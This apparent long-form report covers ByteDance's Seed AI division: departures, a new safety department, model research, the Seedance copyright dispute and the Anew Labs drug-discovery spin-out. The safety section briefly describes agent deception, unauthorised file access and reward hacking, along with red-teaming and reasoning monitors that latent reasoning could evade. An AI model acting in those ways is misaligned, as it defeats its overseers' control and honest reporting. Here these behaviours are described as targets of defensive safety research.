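Zhang reported that month that Meta had made ByteDance one of its main recruiting targets. More than 800 American employees had left TikTok since July 2024, and roughly 10% of them had joined Meta. These figures cover TikTok, so they don't directly measure departures from Seed. They do illustrate a disadvantage of having an office in Silicon Valley, where rivals can hire ByteDance's staff without asking them to relocate.

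Quanquan Gu, who had worked on biology models, left ByteDance in June 2026. Gu later told a LatePost podcast that the team had spent months discussing and testing some technical proposals before settling on the original idea. The complaint is consistent with what Wu found when he interviewed the researchers. Gu had first-hand knowledge, but this is one former employee's account, and Leiphone, which reports the remark, does not link it to Gu's decision to leave. ByteDance merged the overlapping foundation-model teams two months after Gu left.

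Huang Wenhao, who led model evaluation and had co-founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had also left by October and was reportedly considering a new company. TMTPost speculates that Seed's increasingly narrow jobs no longer suited someone who had built whole models. Reports also said that Zhou Chang, who ran image and video generation, was leaving to start a company working on AI for the physical world. Leiphone found conflicting accounts of this and could not establish a connection with the August reorganisation, which had moved some vision research out of Zhou's control.

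### The Alignment & Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026 the Shanghai news site The Paper reported an internal email announcing a new safety department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend and stay within safety limits, including when it carries out a long task on its own. Preparedness means getting ready for dangers that may appear as models become more capable, according to 郑's article *字节Seed单设安全部门* on a Chinese financial news site.

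Yan Lin, who had led alignment work on the Doubao models, heads the department and reports directly to Wu. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the existing Responsible AI team and some of the Chat staff were to transfer to the department. The ten researchers Seed began seeking the next day would therefore add to an existing group, whose size ByteDance has not disclosed.

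Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that The Paper called Seed the first leading Chinese AI lab with a standalone safety and alignment department. Other Chinese labs also do safety work, but mostly within their companies' general compliance systems, according to 杨's *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (2026).

The ten positions are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and Seed did not say how many would go to each city. iFeng's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026) gives the department's three lines of work:

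- Basic safety systems. The department will write rules for how models should behave, build tests of their safety and improve their ability to recognise and resist risks.
- Continual improvement of safety training. Researchers will look for better methods at every stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. They will also set models to attack one another automatically, so that each weakness they find can be used to strengthen the defence.
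- Protection against unknown risks. This includes training that still works in situations the developers did not foresee, and ways to monitor dangerous behaviour, block it and trace its cause.

ByteDance has also advertised for a researcher in the department in the United States, with a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000. The job is mainly about the safety of agents. An agent with access to files, code and outside services can do damage directly, while a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. The researcher would use reinforcement learning to reduce deception, unauthorised actions and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task.

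For such training, researchers might build an artificial office task in which the quickest solution requires a file that the agent has no permission to open. The agent would lose points for opening it and gain them for checking its permissions or asking the user. Researchers would also have to reward it for finishing permitted tasks, or it may learn that doing nothing is safest. ByteDance recognises this difficulty in the posting, saying it wants agents that stop when they should "without sacrificing useful autonomy". It also wants the safe behaviour to survive later training and carry over to new tasks.

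Other duties include testing whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researcher would build automated attacks on Seed's models and look for signs of trouble in an agent's actions, its written reasoning and the model's internal activity. ByteDance requires practical experience in at least one relevant area, such as training models or building agents, but not a degree.

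The experience ByteDance prefers for these jobs helps explain why it is recruiting in San Jose. It is looking for people who have studied how to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors, or how to keep control of a model that cannot be trusted. If The Paper is right that no other leading Chinese lab has a separate safety and alignment department, such people may be hard to find in China. The supply of specialists is a more convincing reason to recruit in America for these jobs than for the general language model jobs.

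Chinese regulation is another likely influence on the department. 郑 reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidance on AI agents in May 2026. It requires that users have the final say over an agent's decisions and that agents stay within the authority they are given. It also calls for attack detection, permission controls and outside testing, which are all close to the new department's duties. 郑 doubts that regulation alone explains the change, because Seed's newer models already carry out tasks across several tools, so their mistakes can now become actions.

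Most of what ByteDance has announced is a promise. Seed said it would give the department computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne. Seed gave no figure, and "comparable" could refer to the total or to the amount per researcher, a large difference for a small group. It also said it would seek independent testing and work with universities and research institutions. AsiaOne and Yicai Global do not name an outside tester or give a date for the first test.

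The public information mostly covers the department's leader, its place under Wu, its fields of work and the requirements for the American job. When ByteDance announced the department, it had not disclosed whether Yan's staff could demand further tests, suspend a feature or take part in decisions to release a model. 郑 considers this the central question and contrasts Seed with Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to specified levels of capability. A safety department that finds a serious problem may have little effect if product teams can release the model anyway.

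## The work on language, image and video models

Most of Seed's American postings are for work on the models that its new safety department is supposed to check. Bloomberg's list of jobs began with data work, the first step in developing those models.

### International data

Bloomberg quoted the phrase "producing international data" without explaining it. The phrase most likely means preparing material to train and test models for users outside China. AI companies generally do this in similar ways.

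Developers start by collecting text in the languages they need. They remove duplicates, spam and personal details, then score what remains for quality. Software does most of the sorting, but people have to label examples to train it. Readers of Indonesian, for example, might mark a few thousand pages as good or bad, and engineers would train a small model on those labels and run it over billions of pages. Without their labels, a filter may keep badly translated advertising and discard good writing that looks unusual.

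In a talk on 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia of Seed cited an industry estimate that leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens are synthetic, meaning generated by other models. According to iFeng, Zhu said that producing 100 trillion synthetic tokens might take 1,000 trillion tokens' worth of computing. Synthetic text is also a poor substitute for foreign data, since a model with little knowledge of Indonesia will generate poor Indonesian examples. Zhu said Seed was spending heavily on its own data pipelines and on buying data legally.

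Writers compose the sample answers used for instruction tuning. For example, an American who asks for help with a rental dispute needs a reply that fits the law of the relevant state and is written in natural American English.

Local customs matter in preference alignment too. Suppose a user in Seattle asks how much to tip for a $60 haircut, and a model gives two equally polite and fluent answers. Answer A says that the price includes service and no tip is necessary. Answer B suggests $9 to $12. An American would choose B, because 15 to 20% is customary. Someone who has lived only in China, where tipping is rare, could reasonably choose A.

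Developers use many such choices to train the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual method, the predicted probability that people prefer B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is B's score minus A's. If the reward model initially gives A 1.2 and B 0.2, then *d* is −1 and the probability is 27%. Because the American chose B, the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.3. Training changes the scores to reduce the penalty. If A's score falls to 0.2 and B's rises to 1.7, the probability becomes 82% and the penalty 0.2. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. If the people comparing the answers had picked A, the same process would have trained the chatbot to give Americans bad advice.

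Writing tests takes the same local knowledge, and a lot of labour. For *CL-bench Life* (Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, 2026), annotators made 405 problems from everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and exercise logs, and wrote 5,348 criteria for marking the answers. Each problem took about 13 hours, so the whole set took more than 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A company can't make an American test of this kind by translating a Chinese one, because people in the two countries joke, abbreviate and make plans differently.

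### The language models and the plan for a larger one

Seed released Seed 2.1, the successor to Seed 2.0, in June 2026. Zhu's December talk was the first in which a Seed manager publicly set out the division's technical approach. Zhu said there was a fairly clear gap between ByteDance's models and the best American ones, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that ByteDance was not certain of catching up. Companies rarely say this about their own products, so the admission is stronger evidence than favourable launch-day scores. But it also supported Zhu's argument that ByteDance needed patience and a great deal of computing power.

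The gap may be partly due to Seed's refusal to use distillation, the training of one AI model on the answers of another. ByteDance's leaders confirmed this policy at an internal meeting in July. In August, DoNews reported that the policy had caused ByteDance's models to fall behind those of its rivals, and that co-founder Zhang Yiming supported it anyway.

Zhu agreed that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. Training a new model on several trillion tokens of another model's output will improve it quickly. But the borrowed data also hides faults in the developers' own work, so they cannot tell whether their pre-training was good, and they never learn how the other company made the data. Zhu also expects the benefit to shrink, because future models may do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave less to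 copy.

These are good reasons for a lab that wants to overtake the leaders, but weaker ones for a company that only needs a good chatbot, and ByteDance already has the most popular one in China. Zhu accepted that the decision could seriously harm ByteDance if the company fell behind.

Seed has less computing power than its American rivals, and much of its research has gone into using it more efficiently. One result is Hyper-Connections, a design from late 2024. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, *x*, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer normally calculates *F*(*x*) and adds it to *x*, so all the layers read from and add to the same running total. Hyper-Connections keeps several running totals, and the model learns during training how much each layer should take from and add to each one. With four totals, a layer reads the weighted mixture *h*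 = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + *a*₃*x*₃ + *a*₄*x*₄, calculates *F*(*h*) once, and adds a different share of the result to each total.

The computation-heavy step, *F*, still happens only once per layer, so the extra totals add little computation. They give later layers more ways to use earlier results. Zhu said the idea had led to a related design at DeepSeek. In 2024, Seed also released veRL, a free program for reinforcement learning that many other developers now use.

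Seed has also studied the weaknesses of its rivals' methods for saving memory. A model processing a long document stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. DeepSeek's models compress these numbers in blocks. According to DoNews, Seed's researchers found that with this compression, the models' ability to retrieve information from long texts rose and fell in a regular cycle, by as much as 40 percentage points. The likely explanation is that a fact's position within a block affects how easy it is to find.

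Zhu said Seed's next model will be much larger, because a large model can learn from valuable information that appears only rarely in its training data. Zhu did not give a size. In August DoNews reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, led by Xiang Liang and Shen Ke and aimed particularly at programming. TechNode said the plan was at an early stage and had not been officially announced. In November a commentary, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, interpreted a new paper by the Seed researcher Zeng Yan as a "10 trillion" road map. This outside interpretation is weaker evidence of ByteDance's plans than Zhu's talk.

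A model of 5 trillion parameters would be hard to train, partly because of the memory it would need. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would take up 10 terabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores corrections and running averages. That comes to roughly 80 terabytes, the full memory of 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before the model processes any text. Seed is therefore working on training with less precise numbers, which take up less memory, and on keeping large training runs stable. A larger model also needs more good data, or much of its extra capacity is wasted.

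### Seed Edge

In one Seed Edge job posting, seen by Bloomberg and quoted in The Star, ByteDance promises models with "human-like learning abilities, interaction capabilities, and tool-use proficiency". Human-like learning is the most ambitious of these aims. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends. The model can use what is in the current conversation, but retains none of it afterwards unless other software saves notes. A new employee, by contrast, improves over several weeks by making mistakes and being corrected.

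A model could gain similar experience through interaction and tools. An agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message gets feedback that nobody had to prepare. Zhu said the next stage of AI would depend on such feedback from the real world, in areas with no standard answer to learn from. Seed is also training its general model to control robots by producing movement instructions directly, without a separate movement module.

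In April 2026, models still had trouble with a simpler kind of learning, which was to use information given in the conversation. *CL-bench Life* gave ten leading models all the information they needed to solve its problems, but they solved an average of only 13.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. In group chats, models often confused who was who. OpenAI and others have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a better guide to the task's difficulty than to what AI can do now.

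Seed Edge's best-known result is Ouro, a language model that its researchers released in October 2025. Ouro sends each token through the same layers several times, whereas an ordinary language model does so once. A 24-layer model that uses its layers four times does as much calculation as a 96-layer model but stores the parameters of only 24 layers. This makes sense when memory is scarcer than processing time, or when a problem requires more reasoning but no additional knowledge. However, every answer takes longer than one from an ordinary 24-layer model.

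Nearly a year later, reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar design, according to iFeng. If so, Seed Edge was early to an idea that a leading lab also found useful. Looping also fits Zhu's prediction about distillation, because the model does its extra thinking in numbers instead of words. This would make work harder for Seed's safety researchers, who are supposed to look for signs of trouble in what a model writes while it reasons.

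In 2026 Seed also published EdgeBench, a set of very long tasks for agents, and reported a new scaling law for agents that learn in real environments. A scaling law is a regular relationship between resources and results, such as errors falling by the same percentage each time the amount of practice doubles. With a reliable scaling law, developers can use short, cheap experiments to predict whether a long one is worth the money.

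Work like this may take years to produce results. Zhu said ByteDance had abolished performance reviews for Seed Edge, which goes further than the "long-cycle evaluation" in its American postings.

### How Seedance and Seedream work

Seedance generates video with sound, and Seedream generates and edits still images. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (Team Seedance, 2025), a technical report on an earlier version of the video model, describes the method most clearly. The model is a diffusion transformer, which learns to turn random noise into video.

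In a common form of this training, the software blends a real clip, *x*, with random noise, *n*, to get (1 − *t*)*x* + *tn*, where *t* ranges from 0 (the intact clip) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives the blend, the value of *t* and a written description of the clip, and predicts *n* − *x*, the direction from the clip towards the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction, with the user's prompt in place of the description. Developers usually work with a compressed version of the video, because the full set of pixels would be too large.

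Seedance 1.5 pro can follow a prompt only if the descriptions in its training data are good, so Seed built a system to write detailed captions for both picture and sound. Seed also selected clips with expressive movement and sound that matched the picture. The model has one branch for images and another for audio, and the two exchange information as they generate the clip. This helps the model match speech to lip movements, which is harder when a separate program adds the sound afterwards.

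After pre-training, Seed fine-tuned the model on high-quality clips and used human preferences to improve it further. Separate scores for movement, appearance and sound replaced the single score in the haircut example. Finally, Seed made the model more than ten times faster. Each step from noise to video runs the whole network again, so much of the gain came from training the model to use fewer steps. Engineers also call this distillation, but Seed's model learns from Seed's own slower version, so the practice does not conflict with the policy that Zhu described.

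*Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) is mostly about test results and gives few details of the model's design. Users can combine text with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. For example, they might supply a photograph of a character, a clip with the camera movement they want, and a recording of a voice. The model generates videos of 4 to 15 seconds at up to 720p. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released on 31 July, makes 30-second clips and accepts 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips, according to DoNews. Version 3.0 may follow before the end of the year, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

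Seedream appears to use related methods. *Seedream 4.0* (Team Seedream, 2025) cites the standard paper on latent diffusion, in which a model removes noise from a compressed image. It also cites several papers on removing the noise in fewer steps. A still image has no movement or sound, so there is much less to generate.

### How good the video model is

The best independent evidence comes from Arena, a website where people see two videos from unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led both of Arena's video rankings. It scored 1,450 for videos made from text, while Google's Veo 3.1 came second with 1,371. For videos made from an image, it scored 1,449 and led xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points.

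Arena's scores work much like a reward model's, in that the gap between two scores gives the expected share of votes. Seedance's clear lead of 79 points on text means that voters should prefer it to Veo about 61% of the time, and its slight lead of 29 points on images means about 54%. Both scores were preliminary, and the text score came from only 2,702 votes. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that Seedance was in the top two on Arena and on the rankings of Artificial Analysis, another independent tester.

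ByteDance's own tests show a larger lead. These are the average scores, out of five, for videos made from text. Kling is made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Sora by OpenAI.

| Model | Movement | Following the prompt | Appearance | Sound quality | Matching sound to picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.75 | 3.43 | 3.67 | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
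| Sora 2 Pro | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.73 | 2.59 | 2.88 | 2.62 | 2.54 |

ByteDance designed this test and used earlier versions to guide its own development, so Seedance probably has some advantage. The detailed results are less one-sided than the averages. Veo followed instructions much better when extending an existing video, scoring 2.78 out of three against Seedance's 1.93. Seedance also made lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers. All these results predate Seedance 2.5, and competitors have also had months to improve.

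### The copyright dispute

On 11 February 2026 the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop, and said it took a two-line prompt. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, condemned Seedance 2.0 the next day. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA issued a statement on 13 February, according to the source list on Piracy Monitor, a site about media piracy.

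Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Warner complained about videos of Superman, Batman and *Game of Thrones*. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against "unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness by users".

On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA) sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA told ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave the company until 27 February to list the steps it had taken.

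The MPA also rejected the idea that users were to blame. In the letter, quoted by the news site ArcaMax, it argued that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent and then released it without guardrails. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports the association's position that infringement was built into the product.

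The letter contains two complaints, one about what Seedance generates and one about its training data. A filter can stop the model from generating Superman, but it doesn't address any copies of Superman films that may have been in the training data. To resolve that complaint, ByteDance would have to pay for a licence, retrain the model without the films or persuade a court that the training was lawful.

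*Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance's own technical report, complicates the company's defence by crediting the model with "more accurate results for well-known IP references" in video editing. In the Chinese entertainment business, "IP" often means a famous character or series. The phrase suggests that ByteDance saw recognisable characters as a strength of the product, though it does not prove that the company used anything without permission.

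By 6 March no notable lawsuit had followed, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), although Hollywood studios had sued MiniMax, another Chinese video company, the previous September. Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, called the model a direct threat to American intellectual property in a press release of 17 March, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026).

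ByteDance delayed the American release of Seedance 2.0 but did not withdraw the model. According to The Standard's *ByteDance quietly rolls out SeeDance 2.0 globally*, reports in March suggested that the company had paused the worldwide launch. Later that month, ByteDance offered Seedance to some paying CapCut users in seven countries, including Indonesia, Brazil and Mexico. Parts of Europe followed on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April, nearly eight weeks after the official launch.

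CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes the safeguards that came with this release. Users could not make videos from pictures or clips that contained real faces. Software tried to block protected characters, and an invisible watermark helped the company identify Seedance videos even after someone had altered them or posted them elsewhere. ByteDance also had an outside partner test the rules by trying to get around them. These measures all deal with what users upload or what the model produces, not with its training data.

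ByteDance and the MPA reached an agreement on 17 August. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agreement covers Seedance and Seedream. By then ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro with stronger protections. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) quotes a statement in which the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, spoke of "meaningful guardrails" and several months of constructive talks.

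TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* adds that the agreement applies to TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States. The two sides did not readily share details. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which often records intentions rather than enforceable duties. The published statements mention no payment, no licence for training and no promise by individual studios not to sue. ByteDance seems to have settled the dispute over guardrails for now, but the dispute over training remains open.

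### Which work can be linked to the United States

The language model work has the clearest connection to the United States, because ByteDance has advertised so much of it in San Jose and Seattle, but the postings do not show who built Seed 2.0 or Ouro. The connection is less clear for international data, because it is uncertain from Bloomberg's phrase which tasks ByteDance wanted done in America.

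It is even harder to tell where the video work is done. Bloomberg included image and video generation among the American jobs, but *Seedance 2.0* lists more than 150 contributors in alphabetical order without saying where any of them works. Its references name Lu Jiang, the former Google researcher who later left for Apple, as an author of the paper on the first Seedance. This connects someone with American experience to the project but does not show that an American office worked on it. Zeng Yan, who led pre-training for Seedance, joined ByteDance as a new graduate in 2021, according to 钛媒体.

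ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 a week before Bloomberg's story, and the model's identification code ends in 260128, apparently for 28 January 2026. Anyone who answered an advertisement after reading the story therefore could not have helped to build Seedance 2.0 and, if hired, would have had little more than five months to contribute to Seedance 2.5.

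## The work on drug discovery

Drug discovery was part of Seed's work when Bloomberg wrote about the team's American jobs in February 2026. Four months later, ByteDance moved it into a separate company, Anew Labs. ByteDance researchers had already published several of the models used in the work, with test results, so outsiders can judge it in more detail than much of what Seed does.

### Where AI helps to find a drug

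Drug researchers usually start by choosing a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. AI can search genetic and cell data for likely targets. The researchers then need the target's three-dimensional shape. Finding it in a laboratory can take months, but a structure prediction program can often predict it in minutes. Once they have the shape, they look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. AI models can propose new molecules and estimate which will bind best.

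After that, most of the work moves to laboratories and hospitals. Chemists synthesize the best candidate molecules, and biologists test them in cells and animals. If a molecule still looks promising, the company applies to a regulator for permission to test it in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients. About 90% of drugs fail during trials, and The Next Web's *The company that built TikTok’s algorithm is now designing drugs for diseases* found no clear evidence in May 2026 that AI had improved that figure.

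AI has helped more with the chemistry than with the biology. According to 虎嗅网's *临床资产为零，估值15亿美元* (2026), a September commentary on Anew, molecules found with AI pass phase I trials more often than other molecules but do no better from phase II onwards. A well-designed molecule may be safe and reach its target, but it won't help patients if the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. By mid-2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug discovered by AI.

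### How Protenix predicts a structure

Protenix is ByteDance's open-source counterpart to AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules fit together. ByteDance released the first version in January 2025 and two more in February and April 2026. A researcher could use a model of this type to predict how a possible drug with 30 atoms would sit on a protein made of 300 amino acids.

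1. The researcher enters the protein's sequence, with one letter for each amino acid, and a description of the drug's atoms and bonds. The program treats each amino acid and each atom of the drug as a unit, which makes 330 units.
2. The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other.
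3. A network called the Pairformer builds a table with an entry for every pair of units, 108,900 in all. It revises each entry by considering third units. If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, then A can't be far from C. There are about 36 million combinations of three units, so this step takes a great deal of computing.
4. A diffusion model places all the atoms at random and moves them into position over many small steps, guided by the table. Seedance turns noise into video in a similar way.
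5. The program repeats the fourth step from different random starting points, gives each result a confidence score and puts the highest first.

The confidence score is the model's estimate of how accurate its prediction is. It does not directly measure how strongly the drug binds, because a weakly binding molecule can also have a well-defined position. ByteDance built a separate tool for binding strength, AlphaRank, by training part of Protenix on laboratory measurements. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance had presented some early results by March 2026 but had not released the code.

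### How accurate the predictions are

A common measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. The tester lines up the predicted protein with the real one and measures how far each atom of the drug is from its true position, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The tester then squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root.

For a drug with only four atoms and errors of 1, 1, 2 and 3 ångströms, the squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 9. Their average is 3.75, and the square root of that, the RMSD, is 1.94 ångströms, just under the usual limit of 2. If the last error were 4 ångströms instead of 3, the RMSD would be 2.35 and the prediction would fail. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, which suits drug design because one badly misplaced part can mislead a chemist about the whole molecule.

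FoldBench, a public test set, uses this limit for small molecules. It also requires a score above 0.8 on a second measure, which checks the distances between the drug's atoms and the protein's. For pairs of proteins, it uses a score called DockQ, with a pass mark of 0.23. FoldBench contains 1,522 structures deposited after 13 January 2023, and its developers removed structures too similar to the models' training data.

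In *SeedFold*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025) used FoldBench to test a second ByteDance model, also called SeedFold. They ran SeedFold and an early version of Protenix themselves. For three competitors, AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, they used the scores that FoldBench's developers published. Each score is the share of predictions that passed.

| Model | Protein and small molecule | Protein and protein | Antibody and its target | Protein and DNA |
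|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedFold | 63.1% | 74.0% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| SeedFold-Linear | 66.5% | 74.1% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 64.9% | 72.9% | 47.9% | 79.2% |
| Protenix-0.5 | 62.3% | 71.5% | 41.0% | 71.4% |
| Boltz-1 | 55.0% | 68.3% | 33.5% | 71.0% |
| Chai-1 | 51.2% | 68.5% | 23.6% | 70.0% |

SeedFold was about as good as AlphaFold 3 and clearly better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on small molecules and antibodies. Its leads over AlphaFold 3 were slim. SeedFold-Linear led by 1.6 percentage points on small molecules, or about nine of the 558 cases, and the standard version led by 5.3 points on antibodies, or about nine of 172. Neither version beat AlphaFold 3 on both tasks. Even the best model got the small molecule wrong in about a third of cases, so chemists still need to check important predictions in the laboratory.

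The researchers improved SeedFold mainly by using 512 numbers to describe each pair of units instead of the usual 128. Making the network deeper helped less. SeedFold-Linear uses a calculation for combinations of three units that requires less computation. Doubling a protein's length makes this calculation take about four times as much work, compared with about eight times for the standard one.

SeedFold depends heavily on distillation, the practice that Seed's leaders rejected for language models. Scientists have determined too few structures in laboratories to train a large model well, so the researchers added 26.4 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, an older Google DeepMind model. Experimental structures made up less than 1% of the training examples, but training drew on them half the time. When the researchers removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy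 on single proteins fell immediately. Zhu's objection to distillation may matter less here, because researchers can check a folding model's output against laboratory structures.

ByteDance says that Protenix-v1, the February 2026 version, was the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests when both had the same cut-off date for training data, a similar model size and the same computing budget for each prediction. *Benchmarking open-source tools* reports this claim but did not test it. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, compared with SeedFold's 923 million, and its licence allows commercial use.

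AlphaFold 3 is also an old competitor, dating from May 2024. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, released a tool that The Next Web describes as twice as accurate. Matching AlphaFold 3 in 2026 therefore puts ByteDance among the best developers of open models, but probably not in the overall lead.

Some outside evidence supports the claim that Protenix is a good open model. *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*, a paper by researchers who use Protenix, compares several programs on recently published structures of paired RNA or DNA strands and ranks Protenix among the best open-source tools for RNA. However, the paper names only eight test structures, and the comparison is not evidence about drugs binding to proteins.

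### Designing proteins that bind

ByteDance has published two programs, PXDesign and SeedProteo, that design new small proteins to bind to a target. Structure prediction, by contrast, starts with known molecules.

PXDesign uses a diffusion model to generate a protein shape that fits the target. ProteinMPNN, a program from outside ByteDance, then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Protenix and a version of AlphaFold 2 then predict the structure from the sequence. The researcher discards the design if the predicted structure doesn't match it or has a low confidence score.

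The laboratory measures binding by *K*D, the concentration at which the designed protein occupies half of the target molecules, so a lower *K*D means tighter binding. At a concentration *C*, the protein occupies a fraction *C*/(*C* + *K*D) of the target molecules. At 100 nanomolar, a protein with a *K*D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies 9% of them, while one with a *K*D of 1 nanomolar occupies 99%.

On its *PXDesign* web page, ByteDance Seed counts any design with a *K*D below 1,000 nanomolar as a hit, which is a generous standard for a drug. For five of the six targets, 20 to 73% of the tested designs were hits. The program failed on the sixth, TNF-α, a protein involved in inflammation. The abstract of the *PXDesign* preprint gives hit rates of 17 to 82% for six of seven targets, so the web page and the preprint seem to cover different sets of experiments.

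PXDesign's own developers at ByteDance report that it produces two to six times as many hits as strong competitors such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo. Hit rates depend partly on how many designs a team discards before laboratory testing, so different teams' figures are hard to compare unless one laboratory tests all the designs under the same conditions.

In *SeedProteo*, Qu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared their program of the same name with PXDesign and four outside programs: BoltzGen, BindCraft, RFdiffusion and RFdiffusion3. They generated about 1,000 designs for each of ten targets and counted those that passed a computer check. In one part of the test, the programs chose the amino acids themselves instead of leaving that to ProteinMPNN. SeedProteo's more cautious setting produced 380 passing designs for PD-L1, a protein that many cancer drugs block, while BoltzGen produced 17. For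 IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, the figures were 47 and 5. BoltzGen did better on BHRF1, a viral protein, with 627 passing designs to SeedProteo's 296.

These results are SeedFold's predictions about SeedProteo's predictions. The two models come from the same ByteDance group and have similar designs, so SeedFold may make some of the same mistakes.

In February 2026 the researchers added laboratory results. WuXi AppTec, a contract research company, made and tested ten SeedProteo designs for each of two targets, PD-L1 and the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. The hit rates were 70 to 80%, and the best PD-L1 design bound its target with a *K*D in the picomolar range, at least a thousand times tighter than PXDesign's limit for a hit.

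The measurements are more credible because an outside laboratory made them, but ten designs is a small sample. With seven hits out of ten, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. The researchers had also picked these designs from several thousand, and PXDesign had already succeeded on both targets. They did not report laboratory tests on TNF-α, where PXDesign had failed.

### Anew Labs and its leaders

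ByteDance's AI Lab began recruiting for drug discovery in late 2020. In 2021 Liu Kai, whom English-language reports also call Kai Liu, formed the team that became Anew Labs. He had spent seven years in venture capital, partly at IDG Capital, investing in medicine and biotechnology. Anew was already using its present name before it left ByteDance. The Next Web counted 36 core team members on Anew's website in May 2026.

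Accounts seem to differ on who was in charge because ByteDance had several groups doing related work. Liu led the drug discovery team. Quanquan Gu was the technical lead for SeedFold and SeedProteo, according to both papers. Wenzhi Xiao is the last author, usually the senior researcher, on both 2026 Protenix preprints cited in *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026). Chris Li, who presented Anew's main drug in April, is Anew's head of biology.

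According to 虎嗅网's September commentary, the Anew, SeedFold and Protenix groups had each trained their own models. This helps explain why one ByteDance program appears as a competitor in another's paper. The separate training also resembles the duplication Wu Yonghui found in Seed's language model teams.

ByteDance merged the groups around the time of the separation. Cheng reports in *ByteDance spins out drug discovery unit to test AI4S commercialization* that the structure prediction team joined Liu's team and that a small number of employees left. Gu left ByteDance in June 2026, the same month as the separation, but Cheng does not name those employees or give their reasons for leaving.

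The new company received the drug discovery team, its algorithms and technology platform, and its drug candidates. ByteDance kept control and continues to supply computing power through Volcano Engine. Most reports put the core staff at about 50. *AI制药的陌生来客* (2026), an October article from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer that 虎嗅网 republished, cites an investor who puts the whole company at fewer than 100 people.

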